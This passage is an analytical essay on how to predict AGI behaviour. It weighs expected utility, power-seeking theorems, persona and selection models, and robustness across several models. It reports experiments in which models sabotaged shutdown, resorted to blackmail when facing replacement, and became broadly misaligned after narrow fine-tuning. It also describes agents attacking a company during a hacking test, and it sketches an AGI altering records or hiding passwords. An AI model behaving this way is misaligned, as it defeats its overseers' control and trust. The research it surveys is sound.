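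Until then, a forecast based on present training methods should allow for the chance that AGI won't use them. Suppose the furniture maker is 70% confident that its AGI will be developed from present techniques, and 95% confident that, if it is, it will report its dealings honestly. If the firm has no idea how other designs would behave, the overall probability of honest reports could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. Further research on language models could raise the 95%, but it would not narrow the 30-point range unless it also showed which design developers will use or how the alternatives would behave.

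## How predictions from these models have fared

No system is agreed to be an AGI, so researchers have tested some of these approaches' predictions on existing models, and a few have checked how older predictions about AI turned out. This evidence is indirect, because whatever caused the results may not be present in an AGI. Most of the tests below used models from 2025 or earlier, and they involved questionnaires and puzzles rather than control of a firm's money.

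### Famous predictions up to 2008

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases. The proposal for the first AI conference, held at Dartmouth in 1956, was wildly inaccurate, while Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field from outside in 1965, was right about a great deal. Yet by any reasonable measure available at the time, the conference organisers deserved more trust than Dreyfus. The paper concludes that the usual ways of judging a prediction in advance are worth using but provide only weak evidence. The same caution applies to the first three of the four tests of reliability, because those are the ones a forecaster can apply before a model has any record.

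The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book in 1999 with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. But in two investigations that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). They therefore recommend paying more attention to his model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, than to his judgement.

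Another of their cases is John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which was about whether a program can understand anything. Searle did not offer it as a forecast, but they extract testable claims from it, such as that AI built by manipulating symbols with suggestive labels would not succeed. That claim turned out to be correct.

The fifth case is the most relevant to AGI. In his 2008 paper, Omohundro argued that AI systems would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed. He argued that even a superintelligent chess computer would try to improve itself, adopt a utility function and defend it, protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues split this into two claims. The weak claim is that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives, which they consider nearly certain. The strong claim is that it very probably would, which depends on assumptions that Omohundro did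 not justify.

People are a possible counterexample to the strong claim. Many turn down high-powered careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. If an AI could have any motivation a human can have, the strong claim requires either that AIs would differ from a large part of humanity, or that people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent. An AI might also have a reason not to adopt a utility function. Suppose a purchasing AGI wrote down price and quality as its goals and forgot about the goodwill of its suppliers. It would then sacrifice any amount of goodwill for the smallest saving. An AGI that foresaw this risk, and did not fully understand its own values, might prefer to stay as it was.

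Armstrong and colleagues still value Omohundro's argument as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves. A designer can ask how a real system would differ from the model, and whether the difference makes the system safer.

"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014) reports that all the forecasters it studied were overconfident, and that predictions from models did better than those from expert intuition alone. Its five cases are too few to establish either point, and people may remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. Nobody in 2014 had systems on which to test Omohundro's drives, but researchers have since tested two of them, at least roughly: the drives towards a consistent utility function and towards self-protection.

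### Whether preferences become more consistent

Yudkowsky and Grace both argued that pressure against exploitable systems would make capable AI look more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the results.

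A model often gives different answers when someone repeats a question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a fixed number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Suppose the two variances add to 1 for every pair. If a model chooses oak over ash 84% of the time, oak's average utility is 1 higher than ash's. If it also chooses ash over beech 84% of the time, oak should be 2 above beech, and the model should choose oak over beech 98% of the time. The more often such predictions are right, the better a single utility function describes the model's preferences.

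The researchers compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Property | What they measured | Result as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How confidently the model chooses between outcomes | Confidence rises |
| Transitivity | How often preferences among three outcomes form a cycle | Falls below 1% for the largest models |
| Expected utility | The gap between the utility of a gamble and the weighted average of its outcomes | The gap shrinks |
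| Utility maximisation | How often the model names its highest-utility option when it answers an open question | Rises above 60% for the largest models |

A system that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, so a rate below 1% is far below chance. The utilities come from how consistently the model chooses one option over another, so the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing need not fall halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. In capable models it still fell close to halfway, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

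Utilities predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, less reliably. A prediction that one of the largest models would name its highest-utility option could still have been wrong more than a third of the time.

### How stable the preferences are

These preferences may be less stable than the table suggests, for several reasons. One is that the method pools the results from both orders of the options. If a model always answers "A", it will choose the parrot half the time and property rights half the time, and the method will record it as indifferent. That may be a fair description of its underlying preferences, but a supplier deals with an AGI one offer at a time. If the AGI always took the first offer on the list, suppliers would compete to be listed first. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently when the framing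 changed, so the problem may be smaller for those models.

The answers can also depend on how directly someone asks. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright. Mazeika and colleagues think the pattern of choices reveals its implicit values. To predict how the model would allocate medicine, a forecaster would need to know which answer is closer to its actual behaviour, and the questionnaire can't establish that.

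The study's results on waiting show a third problem. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. Larger models' choices better fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. People discount the future in much the same way, which can make their preferences reverse.

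Suppose the purchasing AGI values a reward n months away at 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its full amount. It will prefer a £1,000 rebate now to £1,150 in two months, which it values at £958. But if both payments are a year further off, it will prefer the £1,150, which it then values at £479, to the £1,000, which it values at £455. If the AGI doesn't look ahead, a trader could use it as a money pump by charging it a penny to swap the earlier rebate for the later one, waiting a year, and charging it another penny to swap back. Greater capability might therefore remove preference cycles among parrots and property rights but leave this different inconsistency. The study did not offer models such a pair of swaps, so nobody knows whether they would accept them.

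The trend towards consistency, if it is real, may come from the text the models learned from rather than from pressure to avoid exploitation. As models got larger, their utilities also became more similar, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. People who write about money, health and politics mostly prefer more of a good thing to less, and a better model learns these patterns more accurately. In that case, the prediction from the money-pump argument was correct but its explanation was wrong, and an AGI that learned mainly from its own experience might be less consistent.

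### The "hot mess" hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal, which is almost the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. In every category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

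This could reflect how much the observers know about each subject. People know a great deal about the conflicting aims of a politician or a university and very little about those of an ant, so the ant may seem more single-minded than it is. A better test would measure behaviour directly.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, attempted this, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

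error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose three systems estimate the price of a load of timber that really costs £100:

| Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £110 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
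| £90 or £110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| £98 or £104, equally often | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

The third system is by far the most accurate, yet it is much more incoherent in this sense than the first. The measure describes the kind of mistakes a system makes, so a system can become more incoherent while making fewer and smaller ones.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on science questions, general knowledge, coding tasks and safety questions. The models usually made at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

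Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. It is still unclear whether the length itself caused this, because a model that becomes confused may both reason for longer and give an unusual answer. When the researchers told models to use more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which makes length alone a less likely cause.

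The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger versions of Qwen3 were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the team calls that trend noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

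Hägele and colleagues infer that failures by advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had a clear correct answer, and they don't think training had rewarded the wrong thing to any important extent. They acknowledge that when training does do this, it could become the main source of error as other sources shrink. The study therefore provides little evidence about an AGI that has learned to pursue low recorded costs instead of low true costs.

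Whether an AGI's mistakes look consistent also depends on what counts as the same mistake. If an AGI always hid money in the same place but moved it through a different account each time, it would look erratic to someone who recorded the accounts but consistent to someone who recorded where the money ended up.

Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. Averaging nine estimates from the third system in the table would cut its variance from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. A firm could do this with price estimates, but not with an action it can take only once, such as signing a contract.

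### Whether the two studies conflict

Mazeika and colleagues asked whether one ranking of outcomes fits a model's answers to many different questions, while Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model makes the same mistake each time it repeats a task. A system can rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically.

For example, suppose the purchasing AGI chooses oak over ash 60% of the time, ash over beech 60% of the time, and oak over beech 69% of the time. A utility function fits these figures almost perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues counted a 60% preference the same as a 99% one when they scored how well utilities fitted, so this AGI would score very well. Yet it would go against its own ranking in 31% to 40% of purchases, depending on which two woods it was choosing between. Capable models were usually more decisive than this when they answered with a single letter.

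The length of the task probably explains more of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models for one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the most variation when models reasoned for a long time. When Sonnet 4 answered in its own words a question about being disconnected, its response was different almost every time. In both studies, larger models were more consistent on easy questions. The hot mess hypothesis does best on long, hard tasks, which Mazeika and colleagues did not test.

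An AGI would do many long, hard tasks. If both patterns continue, the furniture maker could use a utility function to predict which of two timber offers its AGI will accept, but would be less able to predict how the AGI will handle a three-month dispute with a supplier. Neither study shows that the patterns will continue, and neither offered a model a series of trades that would expose it to a sure loss.

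### Whether models resist shutdown

Omohundro's drives include self-protection, and the theorems about staying switched on give a mathematical reason to expect it for most goals. Mazeika and colleagues' questionnaire provides mixed evidence. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, as the bias towards keeping one's goals would predict. But as models became more capable, their liking for power without force did not change, and they became more averse to power that involves force. The researchers caution that these answers do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

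Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, ran a more direct test in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged it less often.

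Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, ran a similar experiment to find out why. The team varied the instructions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the maths task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| The user says in advance that a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
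| The user says that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is complete | 100% |

Under the last three sets of conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 attempts each. The team counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt to submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of attempts.

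If Gemini had a strong desire to survive for its own sake, it should also have resisted shutdown after finishing the maths, and most of all when told it would be replaced, but it resisted in neither case. The results fit better with a model that tries to complete its task and is unsure which instruction takes priority. In its reasoning, Gemini also often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the cases where it was not warned and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it was warned and still failed to comply.

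The DeepMind team does not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival. Even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and resistance to shutdown might return in a different environment. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they did not eliminate the resistance. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in the DeepMind environment and found it less effective than the team's own wording. A small change in wording can therefore have a large effect, which makes the experiment a poor measure of what models would do elsewhere.

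In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the results are what instrumental convergence predicts. An agent may resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The critic took the results with clearer instructions to show that today's models give more weight to following instructions than to the benefits of staying on. On this view, developers would have to write such an instruction for every unwanted behaviour they could think of. The critic also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning.

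One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model resists shutdown only because of a task in its instructions, developers can add an instruction that obedience comes first. This would be much less likely to work if training had given the model a goal of its own that it pursued in every situation. The critic thought the difference less important, because models could work out the advantages of staying on each time they received a task.

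The critic is right that the theory doesn't require survival to be a goal in itself. The theory also explains why Gemini complied after it had finished the maths, when staying on no longer helped. But the experiment supports only the prediction that some models will interfere with shutdown if it stops them from completing a task and they have no higher-priority instruction to allow it. To predict whether its AGI will resist being switched off on a Friday, the furniture maker would still need to know what other goals the AGI has and how strongly it pursues them.

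Another experiment is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Anthropic placed models in an invented company that planned to replace them. Most resorted to blackmail, even when Anthropic had given them no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same goals as they did. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the replacement's goals were really the same, or reasoned that their own removal would harm the company. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, poor reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but could not tell how much each contributed.

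### Emergent misalignment

No one predicted some of the most important behaviour in recent models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice to a bored user, all in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

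Before publishing, the team tested whether other researchers could have foreseen its results. Participants rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, without being told which ones were real. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as saying that participants found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans later told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

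Hiding the real results was a good precaution because people who already know an outcome tend to think they would have expected it. But Evans described the survey as small, and calling a result "surprising" doesn't show how unlikely a researcher thought it was. A researcher who gave the result a 10% chance and one who gave it a 0.1% chance might both have called it surprising.

None of the general approaches would have helped much in predicting how GPT-4o behaved after it was trained to write insecure code. The expected utility model does not cover how training on code affects a system's other goals. The selection model implies that training would strengthen whatever produced the insecure code, but that could be a narrow coding habit or a general wish to do harm, since both would get the same score. Earlier observations of GPT-4o were no more useful, because it had not behaved this way before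 the extra training.

The persona account does make the broad result more likely, because someone who secretly plants flaws in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the experiment that best supports this explanation. When Betley and colleagues presented almost the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The difference must therefore have come mostly from what the code implied about the intentions behind it.

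The 2026 paper also reports a pattern of activity inside a model that was common to bad behaviour in four unrelated areas and existed before the extra training. Suppressing the pattern during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not received the extra training produced misalignment at a rate of up to 45.4%. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about characters, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it.

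*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. It also cites work showing that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A figure such as 27.7% is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a model scored the same way, but it would poorly predict how often another system will misbehave.

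Researchers have become somewhat better at predicting emergent misalignment since they discovered it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before the narrow training. From this they could partly predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This could help developers decide how to further train a model they already have, but it doesn't help predict the behaviour of an AGI that hasn't been built.

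In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and persisted in models that reason before answering. This gives developers a reason, though a purely empirical one, to expect it in later language models. To predict it in a system with a different design, they would need to know whether that system contained anything like the pattern that the persona researchers found.

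In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's automated scorer, not to steal answers. One would have expected that motive both from the selection model's fitness-seekers and from instrumental reasoning about passing the test.

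### The approaches against the four tests

The table applies the four tests of reliability to each approach. "Missing" means there is no evidence on a point that would matter a great deal for AGI.

| Approach | Does it rule anything out? | Do its assumptions plausibly hold for AGI? | Does its answer survive changes to the simplifications? | Have its predictions come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Very little, until someone specifies the goals and beliefs | Approximately, in situations where inconsistency is costly | Dropping continuity changes little; dropping completeness can change a lot | Mixed: larger models rank outcomes more consistently, but errors on long tasks vary more. Missing: tests with real trades |
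| Power-seeking theorems | Some choices, if one position clearly offers more options | Doubtful, where they treat goals as random | Often not: the answer can depend on how one counts outcomes | Partly: some models resisted shutdown when it blocked a task. Missing: resistance across many real tasks |
| Inference from observed behaviour | Yes, including specific rates of misbehaviour | Only if the AGI resembles the systems observed and doesn't behave differently in tests | Small errors matter little; unspecified changes leave nothing ruled out | Good for some large changes between similar models, poor for others. Missing: forecasts across a large gain in capability |
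| Behavioural selection model | Yes, goals that would have scored badly in training | Plausibly, if developers keep selecting systems by their behaviour | Often not: judgements about simplicity decide between goals with equal scores | The motive in the July 2026 incident fits. Missing: a record of predictions made in advance |
| Persona account | Some combinations of traits that would be unusual in one character | Only if the AGI learns its motivations from human text | Missing: how much further training weakens it | It explains emergent misalignment well, but after the discovery. Missing: a record of predictions made in advance |

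## Whether several models are better than one

Each of these approaches leaves a gap that matters for AGI, and Bales doubts that any single model will turn out to be the true one. Having rejected the three premises of the argument for expected utility (EU), he proposes using a variety of models, each of which provides some evidence and puts some constraints on what we should expect. He names four and leaves the list open:

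| Model | What it describes | What it might predict about the purchasing AGI |
|---|---|---|
| EU theory | Choices between uncertain prospects | It will pay more for varnish when a late delivery would stop production |
| Informal goal-directedness | A system that has goals and usually finds sensible ways to pursue them | It will look for another supplier if its usual one closes |
| Game theory | Choices whose results depend on what others choose | It will offer less at first to a supplier that expects to haggle |
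| Predictive processing | A mind that constantly predicts what it will sense, and reduces its errors by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true | It will chase a delivery that it expected on Tuesday |

Bales expects these models to be limited even in combination, and calls them "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

Bales also suggests that knowing an AGI's goals may matter more than having the right formalism, because a forecaster must know roughly what the AGI wants before EU theory can yield a prediction. For example, someone who knew that the purchasing AGI wanted low recorded costs could foresee that it might alter the records, without checking whether its preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Bales sees some merit in this view, but thinks forecasters can both use EU models and study goals more broadly. He does not explain how to weigh the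 models against each other when they disagree, which is the harder part of using several.

### What a single-agent model can leave out

Most of the predictions so far have been about one system with one set of goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that researchers borrowed this picture from an idealised model of human decision makers. He starts instead from how people develop AI systems and the tasks those systems perform. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, general intelligence consists of a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Some services may be agents, but AI can keep improving without a central agent driving the process.

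The furniture maker could use separate services like these for its purchasing. One would forecast timber prices, a second would order timber, a third would negotiate and a fourth would pay. Together they could do everything the purchasing AGI does, but no part of the system would need to have low costs as its goal. Drexler argues that such a system is not equivalent to a utility-maximising agent, even if each service is rational by itself. The company board that voted in circles is a similar case.

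A single-agent model could mislead the furniture maker by suggesting a motive that these services don't have. It could also miss problems that come from how the services interact. Suppose the forecasting service predicts that oak prices will rise, so the ordering service buys early. The firm is a large local customer, so its orders push the price up, and the forecasting service predicts a further rise. The firm ends up with a warehouse full of expensive oak, and nobody could find the cause by asking what the system wanted.

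Drexler warns that AI services could help people with bad intentions, make addictive products possible and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thinks researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

His claim that AGI agents offer no compelling advantage over services is more doubtful. The furniture maker might well pay extra for one system that runs the whole department unsupervised, instead of four that someone has to coordinate. Since both designs are plausible, a forecaster who considers only one will be unprepared for the other.

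### The case for using several models

Biologists had a similar problem with populations of plants and animals. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagined a model that included everything known to matter, with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations. Some of the quantities would take a lifetime to measure, computers could not solve the equations, and the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to people. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once.

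Models of AGI involve similar compromises. Expected utility theory is general and precise but not very realistic. Replaying real conversations is more realistic and gives precise rates, but only for a model that already exists. The persona account is meant to be realistic about a whole class of AI assistants, but it seldom gives numerical predictions. A forecaster who wants generality, precision and realism will need more than one model.

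Using several models also helps show which results depend on a particular simplification. Levins recommended studying a problem with models that share a basic assumption about biology but simplify everything else differently. When such models lead to similar results, we have what he called a robust theorem.

One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. His first model had two distinct environments and his second had a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics and assumed that populations move towards whatever is best for them, so he added a third model, in which a single gene with two variants determined how well an animal coped. All three supported the claim.

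There is also a mathematical argument for averaging forecasts. If we score a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

squared error of the average forecast = mean squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 that an AGI will resist being replaced. Their average is 0.5, and their variance is (0.4² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.087.

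| Outcome | Error of 0.9 | Error of 0.4 | Error of 0.2 | Mean of the three errors | Error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI does not resist | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.337 | 0.337 − 0.087 = 0.25 |
| The AGI resists | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.337 | 0.337 − 0.087 = 0.25 |

The squared error of the average forecast equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. A variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never has a larger squared error than the models have on average. Averaging helps more when the models disagree more.

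However, the average can easily be less accurate than the best model. If the AGI resists, the 0.9 model has an error of 0.01. If it doesn't resist, the 0.4 and 0.2 models both have smaller errors than the average. Averaging is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell in advance which model to trust. It also helps little when all the models are wrong in the same direction. If the three forecasts had been 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the AGI did not resist, the average forecast would have had an error of 0.64, barely lower than the three models' mean error of 0.647.

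### Whether agreement between false models proves anything

Orzack and Sober (1993) raised a strong objection to Levins's idea of robustness in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. If at least one model in a set is true, whatever follows from all of them is true. But if every model is false, or if we don't know whether any is true, their agreement does not show that the result is true. Every model of AGI leaves something out or gets something wrong, so agreement among these models does not seem to show that a forecast is true.

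Levins's own 1966 paper contains a good example of misleading agreement. A standard equation for population growth implies that species that multiply faster have smaller populations on average, and so does a quite different model with many predators and prey. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it becomes too large, which nobody had intended. The result can reverse if some other predator removes a constant share of the animals. The first equation then becomes

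dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate, K is the number the environment can support, and p is the share the predator takes. The population settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that models are usually partly true, whereas the objection treats each one as simply true or false. He divided a model into a core C, which researchers are confident in or want to test, and a variable part V, which they add for convenience or because it might hold in some cases. If C implies a result R when combined with every admissible V, then C implies R by itself. If researchers have tried only some of the alternatives, they can be more confident that C implies R the wider the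 range they covered. They still need observations to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

A result about pesticides shows how this works. In the simplest model of predators and prey, as Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains, the average numbers are

predators = r/a and prey = m/(ab)

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b measures how well they turn prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the number of predators falls and the number of prey rises. This still holds, at least in relative terms, if the model also limits how large the prey population can get and how much each predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in a regular cycle forever, but a slight change to the model removes that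 result.

Weisberg states the robust result as a conditional. Other things being equal, if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, a general pesticide will help the prey. To apply this to a particular lake, someone has to find out whether the fish there control each other's numbers in this way and whether anything else interferes.

The same applies to the theorems about power. Turner and colleagues define power differently from Tarsney and make different assumptions about the agent, but in all their theorems the agent chooses according to how well the outcomes serve its goals. The agreement between the theorems supports the claim that such agents tend to keep their options open, but it does not show that an AGI will be such an agent or that keeping its options open will lead it to harm anyone.

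Agreement between models may not count as evidence in the way that agreement between measurements does. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines weighing herself on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which read 300 pounds. She should believe them, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all had faults that gave the same wrong answer. But her weight causes the readings, whereas nothing similar connects a model's conclusion to the world. Even if the conclusion is true, its truth does not by itself explain why several models with false assumptions all reached it.

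Philosophers still disagree about how much robustness is worth. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006) defends it as a tool for something "near enough" to confirmation, while Harris argues that appeals to independent probabilities cannot defend it satisfactorily. Her objection is especially strong for AGI, because AGI does not exist and so cannot have influenced any model of it. Experiments on current systems are more like the scales, since the systems' behaviour causes the results. So if a theory and an experiment agree that models resist shutdown when it interrupts a task, that is better evidence than two theories agreeing, although it is evidence about current models.

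### Models with the same authors and assumptions

Models of AGI are also less independent than they look. Turner helped write both the first theorem about staying switched on and the later paper on retargetable decision-makers. Bales thanks both Tarsney and Thornley for feedback on his paper. People who read and correct each other's work may well make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared. Many of these researchers also assume that AGI will be a single agent, so adding another of their models would not reveal the problems that Drexler's model suggests.

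The cost of shared errors can be calculated. If each of n models has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average forecast's error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of four models are uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance to a quarter of one model's. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of one model's, about the same as averaging 1.4 independent models. Adding more such models could never reduce it below 0.6. Nobody knows the real correlation between models of AGI, because measuring it would require many forecasts about AGIs with known outcomes.

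Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are correlated. Suppose a model is twice as likely to predict resistance when the AGI will resist as when it won't, and a forecaster starts with a 50% probability of resistance. If four independent models all predict resistance, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the four are the same model in different notation, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

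A forecaster can reduce this problem by choosing models that are likely to be wrong for different reasons. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed basing expectations about future AI on several "anchors", including current systems, humans, and thought experiments about ideal optimisers. Each can mislead, because current systems may lack abilities that later ones have, humans develop very differently from AI, and thought experiments leave out most of the detail. Since these faults are largely unrelated, a forecaster probably learns more from one model of each kind than from three theorems about ideal agents.

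### Picking the convenient model

Several models also make it easier for people to choose the answer they want. If three published models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 that an AGI will resist being replaced, the company selling it can quote 0.2 and a campaigner against it can quote 0.9.

Forecasters can limit this by stating which models they will use, and with what weights, before they work out the answers. They can also publish each model's forecast alongside the average, so others can later see which models did well. Agreeing on a single model would not solve the problem, because forecasters would still have to make choices within it, such as which utility function to use in expected utility theory.

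### The case for one deep model

Some people think that using several models makes predictions worse. In 2019 Yudkowsky described the theorems behind expected utility theory as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He thought they revealed something about competent agents in general.

If he is right, averaging EU theory with weaker models replaces knowledge with guesses. In the example above, it turned a good forecast of 0.9 into a useless 0.5. Yudkowsky has also compared the problem to judging a perpetual motion machine, whose design an engineer who understands the conservation of energy can reject without studying its gears. The engineer would be wrong to give the machine a 30% chance of working because two colleagues liked the drawings.

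This is a good argument against giving every model the same weight, but pluralism doesn't require that. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the 0.9 model is right, and would otherwise use 0.3, the average of the other two. The combined forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If the AGI resists, the squared error is 0.026 instead of 0.01, so someone with good reason to trust the deep model loses little accuracy by including the others.

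The disagreement is about how much confidence we should have in EU theory as a model of AGI. Conservation of energy has passed a great many tests, and it rules out perpetual motion machines whatever they are made of. EU theory rules out very little about an AGI's behaviour until someone specifies the AGI's goals. Its defenders may be right that it describes something fundamental about competent agents, but even then the furniture maker could not use it alone to predict what its AGI will do next month.

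### Will an AGI resist being replaced?

People can combine models by averaging their forecasts, keeping only the conclusions common to all the models, using each model for the questions it suits, or choosing actions that are safe whichever model is right. These methods can lead to quite different recommendations on the same question.

Suppose the furniture maker tells its purchasing AGI that a newer system will take over next month, and asks it to hand over its records. The AGI would be resisting if it took any unauthorised step to prevent or delay this, such as hiding passwords. One forecaster applies Bales's four models and gets these invented probabilities:

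| Model | What the answer mainly depends on | Probability that the AGI resists |
|---|---|---|
| EU theory | Whether the AGI's goal extends beyond its present job, and whether the new system would serve that goal less well | 50% |
| Informal goal-directedness | Whether the AGI treats the handover as part of its job | 10% |
| Game theory | How the AGI expects the firm to respond | 5% |
| Predictive processing | Whether the AGI has learned to expect a successor | 15% |

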